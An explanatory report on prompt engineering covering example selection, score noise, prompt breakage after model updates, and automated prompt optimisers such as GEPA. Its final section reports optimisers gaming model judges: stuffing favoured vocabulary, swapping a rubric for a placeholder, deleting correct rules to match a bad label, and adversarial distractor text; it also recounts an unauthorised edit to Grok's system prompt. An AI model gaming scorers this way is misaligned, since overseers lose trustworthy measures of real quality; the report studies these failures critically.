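| Dataset | Instructions alone | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples | Rewritten instructions |
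|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% | 56.0% |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Following directions | 66.5% | 71.5% | 68.0% | 69.0% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 90.0% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Social situations | 77.5% | 78.0% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Checking facts | 80.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 81.5% |

Krazius and colleagues stress that no approach was best on every dataset, and that the best setup for a dataset never beat the runner-up by a statistically significant margin. But the two setups were often nearly the same. In mathematics, for instance, the test compared five examples retrieved from a pool of 300 (66.0%) with five retrieved from a pool of 200 (65.5%). The team didn't test whether the difference between using examples and using instructions alone was significant, though in mathematics it was 11.5 points. The results therefore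 give little reason to prefer one way of choosing examples to another, but they don't show that examples are useless.

The pattern across datasets fits the idea of missing information. Examples did nothing for the reading questions, which come with a passage that contains the answer. They helped more with logical fallacies, where the model has to learn how the dataset's authors drew the lines between categories. (Whether software can write better instructions than people is a larger question than this small test can answer.)

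### Do precise words make a prompt steadier?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for the effect of individual words on a much larger scale. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times, which gave 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a high average score across their 11 versions also tended to have a low standard deviation. One accounted for 70% of the variance in the other, and the team calls this relationship a scaling law.

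Much of it may be arithmetic, because on a scale with a ceiling, occasional failures lower the average and widen the variation at the same time, whatever the prompt's wording. If all 11 versions score 90, the standard deviation is zero. If one version drops to 35, the average falls to 85 and the standard deviation rises to 16. The rewrites also weren't all equivalent. Some added typos or irrelevant history, and others added vague terms such as "roughly", which can change the right answer.

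Xie and colleagues then counted words and short phrases, and found that technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast", were unusually common in the instructions that scored consistently high. These counts don't show whether the wording or the subject made the difference. A request that mentions an algorithm is probably about programming, and the model may be more consistent at programming than at other tasks.

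In a more direct test, software added technical terms and explicit directions to prompts in six areas. The table shows the judge's scores before and after the additions.

| Task | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Converting formats | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
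| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health questions | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

Scores became steadier in every area, but the new prompts also changed the request. In the team's own example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list became one for QuickSort, a particular sorting method. Naming a method makes the answers more alike, but it makes them better only if the user wanted QuickSort, and Python's built-in sorting would have suited most people. The fall in creative writing would make sense if the extra requirements ruled out good answers along with bad ones. The experiment supports being specific about things the writer cares about, but it gives no evidence that technical vocabulary stabilises a model when the request stays the same.

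### Why the winning prompt disappoints

One of Liang and colleagues' participants described building a prompt that seemed really good, then trying it on new inputs and finding it terrible. A team can have a milder version of this problem even if it tests every prompt on a reasonable number of examples, because picking the prompt with the highest score also favours prompts that happened to suit those examples.

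Suppose the appliance company writes 20 prompts that are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 50 labelled tickets. The standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 points. Some prompts will get lucky and others unlucky. If the errors were independent, as they would be with 50 different tickets for each prompt, the best of the 20 would score about 90% on average. The company would believe that its tuning had gained ten points, when it had gained nothing.

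In practice a team tests all its prompts on the same tickets, which makes the illusion smaller. An easy set of tickets raises all 20 scores together and so gives no prompt an advantage over the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two prompts' errors, $\mu$ their true accuracy and $n$ the number of tickets, the best of 20 scores will be roughly

$$\mu + 1.87\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}}$$

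where 1.87 is the average height, in standard deviations, of the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution. The correlation equals the share of variance that comes from question difficulty, as opposed to the prompt. Brittlebench put the prompt's share at about half for most open-weight models, which would make $\rho$ about 0.5 and the winner's expected score 87%. With a prompt share of a quarter, $\rho$ would be 0.75 and the winner would score about 85%. Shared tickets don't remove the other source of error, though. If the 50 tickets happen to be unusually easy, every prompt will look better than it is.

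Real prompts differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually helps somewhat. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 4. The variances are 4 and 16, so on average only a fifth of the winner's lead is real. The top scorer of 20 would appear to beat the average prompt by about 8.4 points, but its true advantage would be about 1.7.

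To correct for this, the company could choose a prompt using 100 of its 200 labelled tickets and test only the winner on the other 100, the held-out set. Luck on the first 100 doesn't affect the score on the second, so the new score is right on average, although it still has a standard error of about 4 points at 80% accuracy. Krazius and colleagues did this for the instructions that their software rewrote, using separate questions to find errors, choose a version and test it.

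Dingler describes tuning without a held-out set as manual overfitting, because the writer keeps adjusting the prompt to suit the few inputs on the screen. He also notes that tests cost money on every run, while trying a prompt by hand costs almost nothing. The charge is small for short prompts. Running 20 prompts on 50 tickets of 200 tokens each would cost about $1.60 in input at Claude Fable 5.2's price. Labelling the tickets takes far more effort, so it is tempting to use them all for tuning and hold none out.

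Published results can have the same flaw. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers often credited a model with learning from a handful of examples when they had used many more labelled examples to choose its prompt. When Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only the handful of examples, the prompts did little better than ones picked at random.

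A held-out set also stops being a fair test once it has been used to revise the prompt. If the company's staff read the winning prompt's mistakes on the second hundred tickets and rewrite the prompt to fix them, they need newly labelled tickets to find out how well the revised prompt works.

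## What happens to a working prompt when the model is updated or replaced?

Suppose the appliance company's prompt has passed its held-out test and the program is sorting tickets well. The prompt's author chose its wording by watching how one version of one model answered, so the test result holds only for that version and the conditions around it. Any of these can change while the prompt stays the same:

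- The provider may release new weights, sometimes under the same model name.
- Default settings may change, such as how much the model reasons before it answers.
- Someone may edit instructions that the prompt's author never sees, such as a shared system prompt.
- A tool that feeds text to the model, such as a search function, may return different material.
- Customers may start writing about a new product.

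### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent identical prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One prompt asked whether a number was prime and told the model to work step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average response also shrank from 821 characters in March to about four in June, when it usually wrote just "No".

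Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The March version typically listed the divisors it needed to try, then answered without doing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the test was not evidence of lost ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from months of initial training, whereas providers regularly alter its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning.

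Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. On the combined test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Dingler and others now quote these figures. The objection about primes doesn't apply to this version, although a model that always answered "no" would score 50% on it. If the results on primes stayed the same, the March GPT-4 must have got about 70% of the composites right, which is better than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so their composites were unusually hard. The June version may still have had whatever skill the March version showed, but this prompt no longer brought it out.

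A program that depends on the answers can break either way. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for code and nothing else, and the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had started putting formatting marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct, but agreed that such changes can break a product. The ticket sorter would fail in the same way if a new version answered "Category: refund" instead of "refund".

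### Do newer versions keep the old correct answers?

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran a much larger test in October 2026. Using two fixed prompts, they had 23 model versions grade how well a passage answered a search query, from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. With the UMBRELA prompt, the model gives a grade directly, while EXAM derives the grade from the model's ratings of how well the passage answers a list of narrower questions. The table shows how often the models matched the human grade exactly on one of the two datasets.

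| Update | UMBRELA, before and after | EXAM, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8%, 35.6% | 39.0%, 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 8B | 58.1%, 42.8% | 47.9%, 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B to Qwen3.5 9B | 42.8%, 36.1% | 15.2%, 56.4% |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 23.0%, 35.9% | 14.1%, 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0%, 46.7% | 52.6%, 52.3% |

Moving to GPT-5 Mini hurt one prompt and helped the other, so a new model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will work with a particular prompt.

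Yu and colleagues also counted regressions, cases where the old version was right and the new one wrong. With UMBRELA, the regression rate was 28.0% when GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini. They describe this as over a quarter of the old model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures imply that it is a share of all grades. GPT-4o Mini was right about 58% of the time across both datasets, so losing 28% of its correct grades would have lowered the score by at most 16 points, but it fell by 21. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong nearly half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right.

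The smallest change was from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, with a regression rate of 2.3%, which amounts to about 5% of the grades the older version got right. Some of these regressions may be due to chance. Average accuracy barely moved when the team repeated the Gemini runs three times, but individual answers can change while the average stays stable, as Yorke's repeated judgements showed.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new versions' written reasoning for nearly 12,000 regressions in the Gemini Flash series. With UMBRELA, the most common fault, at 31%, was focusing too narrowly on a single keyword or detail. With EXAM, 18% of the regressions had sound reasoning followed by a score that contradicted it. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand.

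*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports a search across six benchmarks for signals that predict which answers an update will break. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code. The company therefore can't count on finding every broken ticket by checking only those where the new model's confidence is low.

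Format failures also recur with newer models. In a small manual test of Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure without announcing it, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure.

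### Moving a prompt to a different model

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured what a prompt loses when it moves between models. They used software to search for the best prompt for each model. If $A(M, p)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ with prompt $p$, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the best prompts for the old and new models, the transfer gap is

$$A(M_{\text{new}}, p_{\text{old}}) - A(M_{\text{new}}, p_{\text{new}})$$

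On the HumanEval programming problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 98.37% with its own best prompt and 92.27% with GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.47% with its own prompt and 68.70% with GPT-5's, while GPT-5 lost only 2.4 points with Llama's prompt.

This gap will nearly always be negative, because the comparison is with the best prompt the search could find for the new model. It shows what a company gives up by not tuning again, but an old prompt with a large gap may still beat an untuned one. Studies that compare transferred prompts with an untuned starting prompt give more mixed results:

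- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), advice distilled from a model's own reasoning raised its score by 3.5 points on average, and advice from another model raised it by 1.3.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that four models solved significantly more chess puzzles with prompts tuned for other models, but that the benefit depended on which model received the prompt. A prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.
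- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts tuned for other models lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Nearly 10% of individual answers changed.
- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but generally by less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.

Some prompts transfer to other models much better than others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes software that shortened solved examples as far as it could while they still worked on one model, then gave them to five other models. Examples shortened for Gemma-2 9B worked on all five, averaging 96.7% on following the task's constraints, while those shortened for Qwen2.5 32B worked on none.

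*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports, from a workload of 128,000 labelled examples, that instructions about meaning carried over reliably between model families, while instructions that enforced an output format did not. On that evidence, the company's rule that a request for money back counts as a refund should still work after a change of model, but the instruction to answer in one word may need rewriting. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to differences in how developers train their models. Llama 3, for example, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack.

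### What laboratories tell customers to change

The easiest changes to find are those that make requests fail. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 returns an error if a program tries to turn off reasoning or set a fixed reasoning budget. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers whose agent consults a second "advisor" model to update that model's name too, and to remove an old speed setting. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* offers a command that automates the migration.

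When a prompt behaves differently on a new model, no error message appears. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* covers differences in how the model follows instructions, uses memory and handles long tasks. Anthropic warns that prompts written for Claude Opus 4.8 may need updating, and suggests checking which old instructions, tools and safeguards are still needed.

Instructions written for an older model can make a newer one work worse. Magnet's *Your AI Instructions Have a Shelf Life* summarises guides from three laboratories. Anthropic tells users of Opus 5 to delete instructions to double-check work, because they make the model check too much and waste tokens. Google tells users of Gemini 3 to simplify their prompts, stop forcing step-by-step reasoning and remove temperature settings left over from Gemini 2.5, because those settings can make the model repeat itself. OpenAI advises keeping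 the prompt essentially the same when first switching to GPT-5.2. This is compatible with the other advice if users test the old prompt on the new model before deleting instructions. If they changed both at once, they couldn't tell whether the model or the prompt had caused a difference.

Keeping the same prompt after an upgrade can also lose some of the benefit of the new model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* found, in an experiment with 3,750 people, that about half the gain from a better model on a task with a clear goal came from people changing how they prompted it.

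### Prompt debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Dingler defines prompt debt as the liability that builds up when people make prompt-based systems by trial and error. It includes prompts that have no owner or tests, phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, and hidden dependence on one model version.

Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, studied code comments in which developers admit to shortcuts or unfinished work, known as technical debt. They used software to find 6,042 such comments in 93,142 Python files, collected in January 2024 from public projects that used language models, and classified a sample of 998 by hand. Of these, 66 (6.6%) concerned prompts, such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". This was the largest category specific to language models, ahead of settings such as temperature (45 comments) and frameworks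 for connecting models to software (43). More than 80% of the sample concerned kinds of debt found in any software.

If the sample is representative, the whole collection contains about 400 comments about prompt debt. That is few for so many files, but Dingler argues that most prompt debt is silent, because developers can't admit that an update has made a prompt worse without a test that reveals it. The argument is plausible, though nobody has measured silent debt, and the lack of comments doesn't show how much there is.

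### The Grok incident

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on the social network X. When a user asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary, for example, Grok discussed the claims and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours.

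In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not say who had made the change or how many conversations it had affected, though Dingler puts the number in the thousands. The person responsible had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor the replies around the clock.

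Two months later, a different change caused another failure. NDTV reported that xAI attributed it to an update to code that feeds Grok. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and exposed the bot to extremist posts by users, which it then echoed. The underlying language model had not changed. A company that tests only when it changes models would have missed both problems.

### Maintaining the ticket sorter

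The appliance company can start by pinning the model, which means requesting a fixed version by name instead of whichever is newest. This delays the switch to a new version, but providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). Pinning also doesn't stop the tickets or the rest of the company's software from changing.

Next, it needs a written specification so that staff can agree on what counts as a failure. For the sorter, the specification might require a reply of exactly "refund", "fault" or "other" at least 99.5% of the time and the correct label on at least 90% of test tickets. It should also include the rule for labelling tickets from customers who report a fault and want their money back. Dingler recommends storing the specification with the template, the settings and the model's name, and treating a change to any of them as a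 new version.

The company can then turn its labelled tickets into a regression test, a fixed set of cases that it reruns after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including past failures and running the test whenever the model, the prompt template or the documents the system uses change. Even small prompt edits call for a rerun, since *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* shows that such edits can suddenly break the output format. If a model judge marks the answers, the company should also pin the judge's version, because the grades that shifted in Yu and colleagues' study came from models acting as judges.

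Suppose the old version labels 184 of 200 tickets correctly and the new one 186. The new version might have corrected ten of the old version's errors and made eight new ones. The one-point gain has a standard error of about 2 points and could easily be due to chance, so the eight new errors are more informative. If six of them are fault reports that would now go to the accounts team, the company may want to revise the prompt, or run a prompt optimiser again, before switching. It should also run the old version twice to see how many labels change without any update.

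Each run of the test requires

$$\text{model calls} = \text{examples} \times \text{samples per example} \times \text{calls per sample}$$

Testing 200 tickets with five samples of each and one call per sample takes 1,000 calls. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, 200 tokens of input per call would cost $1.60 in total, and 500 tokens of reasoning per call would add $20. A prompt pipeline, in which a program passes data through several prompted calls, costs more. With five calls of that size per sample, one run would cost about $108, and running it after each of 20 edits a month would cost about $2,160. Dingler blames this recurring cost for much prompt debt, because ordinary software tests cost almost nothing to repeat.

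A new version that passes should still reach customers in stages. The company could first have it label live tickets while the old version still routes them, and have staff examine the tickets on which the two disagree. It could then give the new version 5% of the tickets, or 250 a month, and increase the share if no problems appear. Staff should read a sample of the new version's tickets at each stage, since wrong labels don't trigger an error.

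If the new version does badly, the company can roll back to the old one. It needs to restore the old template, settings and model together, because a prompt revised for the new model may not suit the old one. Rolling back is possible only until the provider retires the old model, so the company needs to finish the trial before then.

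## Can software find better prompts than people?

If prompts need tuning again for each new model, it makes sense to automate the work with a prompt optimiser, software that proposes, tests and selects prompts. Optimisers often raise the score of a bare starting prompt by ten points or more. They gain much less over a carefully written prompt, and they can raise a score without improving the model's output.

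### The search loop

Nearly all optimisers propose prompts, score them on labelled examples, keep the best, and use the results to propose more.

Zhou and colleagues presented APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) in 2023. It shows a language model some solved examples, asks what instruction would produce those answers, then scores the suggestions and keeps the highest-scoring one. An optional stage generates more variants, but Chen (2026) notes in *Simplicity Goes Far* that this stage stops helping within a few rounds and is off by default.

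OPRO, from Yang and colleagues, shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and instructs it to write a better one. *P3* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step to improve system prompts.

DSPy, a programming framework, separates what a step must do from the wording that gets a model to do it. For example, a programmer declares that a step takes a support ticket and returns a category, and an optimiser writes the rest of the prompt. According to *SPLICE* (2026), the optimiser can change the instructions and solved examples but not the declared fields or their format. When switching models, the programmer can keep the declaration and search for new wording.

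MIPROv2, an optimiser built into DSPy, prepares candidate instructions and sets of solved examples, then uses earlier scores to decide which combination to test next. On its most thorough setting, it proposes 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, according to *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026).

### How GEPA revises a prompt

A score of 82% shows that a prompt fails on some tickets, but not why. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*, has a language model read a record of the failures. It works as follows:

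1. Split the labelled examples into a feedback set, for finding errors, and a selection set, for comparing prompts. Score the starting prompt on the selection set.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few feedback examples. Record the model's reasoning, any tool results, the scores, and any comments from the scorer, such as an error message.
3. Give the record to a language model, which diagnoses the errors in writing and revises the prompt.
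4. Run the revised prompt on the same few examples. If the score rises, test the prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

Always picking the top-scoring prompt in step 2 can leave the search stuck refining one early success instead of trying other approaches. GEPA instead lists the prompts that scored best on each selection example. It drops a prompt if another scores at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks one of the remaining prompts at random, favouring those that appear on more lists. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the top scorer.

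Suppose the appliance company uses GEPA to improve its ticket sorter's prompt, with 50 tickets for feedback, 50 for selection and the other 100 held out. Prompt A, the original template, gets 41 of the selection tickets right. In one round, GEPA runs prompt A on three feedback tickets, and prompt A mislabels one, the broken blender, as "fault". The scorer's comment is that staff chose "refund" because the customer wants money back. The revising model writes prompt B, which adds the rule that a request for money back counts as a refund even if the product is broken. Prompt B gets all three tickets right, so GEPA tests it on the selection set.

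There, B gets 44 tickets right. It fixes five of A's errors but gets two tickets wrong that A got right, including "Thanks for the money back on the toaster. Now my kettle leaks." Each prompt does better on some tickets, so both stay in the pool. Counting the 43 ties, A is among the best on 45 tickets and B on 48, so the next round starts from B with a probability of 48/93, or 52%. If a ticket like the kettle one then comes up in the feedback set, the revising model may add that past refunds don't count.

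The round took 56 calls to the sorter, 50 of them to score the new prompt on the selection set. Agrawal and colleagues likewise report that GEPA uses most of its calls to compare prompts.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The latest version of the paper compares GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights to favour answers that score above their group's average. The table gives the scores for Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 runs per task, where a run means executing the system on one example and scoring the result.

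| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
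| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer" runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score over the same six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2.

Much of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where GRPO gained only one and three points. On IFBench, GRPO training left the model slightly worse than it started. GEPA beat these particular training runs, but other training methods may do better. GEPA also received written comments on each failure, while GRPO received only a number.

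The starting prompts were also very bare. In HotpotQA, the starting prompt for writing the second search query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version adds an instruction to find documents the first search missed. Anyone who knew how the system worked could have written that instruction, so part of the 20-point gain comes from starting with such a sparse prompt.

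### Why the search sometimes finds nothing

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, investigated why optimisers improve some tasks and not others. Their answer is that the real differences between prompts must be large compared with the luck in their scores. Suppose $N$ prompts each produce $M$ answers to one question, and prompt $n$ gives a right answer with probability $p_n$. If $\bar p$ is the average of these probabilities, the expected variance of the measured scores is

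$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_n \frac{p_n(1-p_n)}{M}}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p_n-\bar p)^2}_{\text{real differences}}$$

Suppose 16 prompts each succeed about half the time, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The second term is then 0.0025. With two answers per prompt the first is 0.117, so luck accounts for 98% of the variance. With 128 answers it falls to 0.0018, and the better prompts begin to stand out. (Brittlebench's single runs couldn't separate the two terms.)

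The team measured how much prompts and chance each affected scores, using 16 system prompts and 128 answers per question from Qwen3 4B. Differences between prompts had a larger effect than chance on IFBench, but chance accounted for most of the variation on AIME's mathematics problems. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model to write better prompts, while the copy that answered the questions stayed the same. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.5% on IFBench, but only from 47.0% to 47.2% on AIME 2025. GEPA produced similar results, with 39.1% on IFBench and 46.9% on AIME 2025.

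More training questions can make it harder to search for a better prompt. Suppose one prompt solves question 1 in 90% of attempts and question 2 in 50%, while another does the reverse. The prompts are 40 points apart on each question, but both average 70%. Gao and colleagues found that differences cancelled in this way on AIME, making prompts harder to tell apart as they added questions. On IFBench, a good prompt tended to help on most questions, so it remained distinguishable from worse ones.

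The p1 method trains on the few questions that best separate the candidate prompts. Training on just two of the 30 AIME 2024 problems raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.0%, and on AIME 2026 from 54.4% to 62.2%. The result depends on which problems are chosen, though. Another pair reached only 50.1% on AIME 2025, and training on one problem lowered accuracy to 45.0%. On the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the best pair raised accuracy by 1.4 points. On IFBench, training on fewer questions made the results worse.

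Better prompts can raise scores on AIME, since Agrawal and colleagues gained ten points on it with GPT-4.1 mini. The gain depends on the model and the starting prompt as well as the task. The appliance company could check its own case with a small test, running several prompts on the same tickets a few times each. If scores vary as much between repeats of one prompt as between different prompts, there is little real difference between the prompts for a search to exploit.

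A search can also fail for other reasons. *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'*, a blog post by lydianottingham, describes an optimiser applied to mathematics problems that Claude Opus 4.5 already solved every time. With no errors to correct, the revising model listed nonexistent faults such as "too vague" and made the prompt longer, which did not change the score. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GEPA, with a budget of about 8,000 scored calls, never improved on the original prompt for making Qwen3 8B endorse users' actions when human advisers did.

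Sometimes the problem lies outside the prompt. *FAPO* (2026) reports that when prompt edits were not enough on HoVer, changing the pipeline raised scores by 25 to 49 points. The main change was searching for documents four or five times instead of three.

### When a higher score isn't better work

An optimiser selects on the score alone, so it favours a prompt that exploits a fault in the scoring as readily as one that does the job better. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical analysis from September 2026, compares three ways of exploiting a score: training the weights, selecting the highest-scoring of several answers, and rewriting the prompt. It illustrates them with an invented model that can give five answers:

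| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true quality starts at 0.31. Scorer A overrates the rare answers d and e. Keeping the highest-scoring of eight answers raises average quality to 0.68, because that answer is usually c. With thousands of answers, it is nearly always e, and quality falls to 0.10. With a mathematical stand-in for weight training, quality also rises, to 0.67, and then falls to 0.40. The stand-in for prompting can shift the probabilities less freely, and quality ends at 0.60.

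That restriction does not protect against scorer B, which overrates the most common answer. The prompting stand-in then reaches a score of 0.87 while true quality drops to 0.04. These calculations use made-up numbers, so they can't show how often real optimisers go wrong. They do show that no method is always the safest, because the damage depends on which answers the scorer overrates.

Wahi also shows that if the scorer's errors lie within a range of width $M$, a change in the model's behaviour can increase the scorer's average overestimate by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answer probabilities have moved. Training can include a penalty that keeps $d$ small. Capping the number of edits to a prompt doesn't keep $d$ small in the same way, because one new line can change every answer.

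The real cases in the analysis come from an earlier field report by the same author, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), which describes months of running optimisers on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. In one case, a model judge checked whether a system's explanations matched the reference ones. The optimiser added vocabulary that the judge scored highly to the prompt, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

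In another case, the optimiser replaced a code-scoring rubric with a placeholder. The model's replies no longer contained scores, so the test software filled in 3 out of 5 every time. Those 3s were closer to the reference scores than the original ratings were, so the optimiser chose the broken prompt. In a third case, a data error had marked a non-compliant contract as compliant, and the optimiser deleted correct tax rules to match that label. These are one practitioner's observations, mostly from small test sets, but each failure has a specific mechanism that other companies could check for.

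Testing on held-out questions catches only some of the ways a tuned prompt can score higher without being better. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), tuning a prompt for GPT-5 on a legal test raised the number of correct answers on held-out questions from 44 to 47 out of 64. When the optimiser received those same questions as feedback, the number rose to 61. New questions expose that kind of memorising but not a judge's bias toward certain words, because the same judge will reward those words on new questions too.

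Wahi's own held-out evidence is also thin. In the largest test, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement was general, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

Optimisers can also break requirements that nobody scores. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, another optimiser that revises prompts from written feedback. On HotpotQA, correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points while valid citations fell by 11 to 42 points. Most of the fall occurred because the new prompts made the model reason before writing its JSON output, and a 200-token limit often cut the reply short. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens nearly eliminated the losses. The ticket program would reject any reply that began with reasoning.

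Whether a higher score is a real improvement can depend on how the model is used. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 by 5.6 points, partly by spelling out the answer key's conventions, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. Those instructions are useful if a program needs answers in that form, but they don't make the model better at mathematics.

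Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking text that would lower a score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so formatting errors may again explain much of the loss.

### How large is the gain over a good prompt?

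Few studies compare optimisers with a prompt that a person has worked on. In the MATH-500 test, a hand-written prompt gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant, while GEPA gained 5.6. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA's revision of a hand-written prompt for reviewing tool calls scored 1.5 and 2.8 points higher on two measures and was 4.5 times as long.

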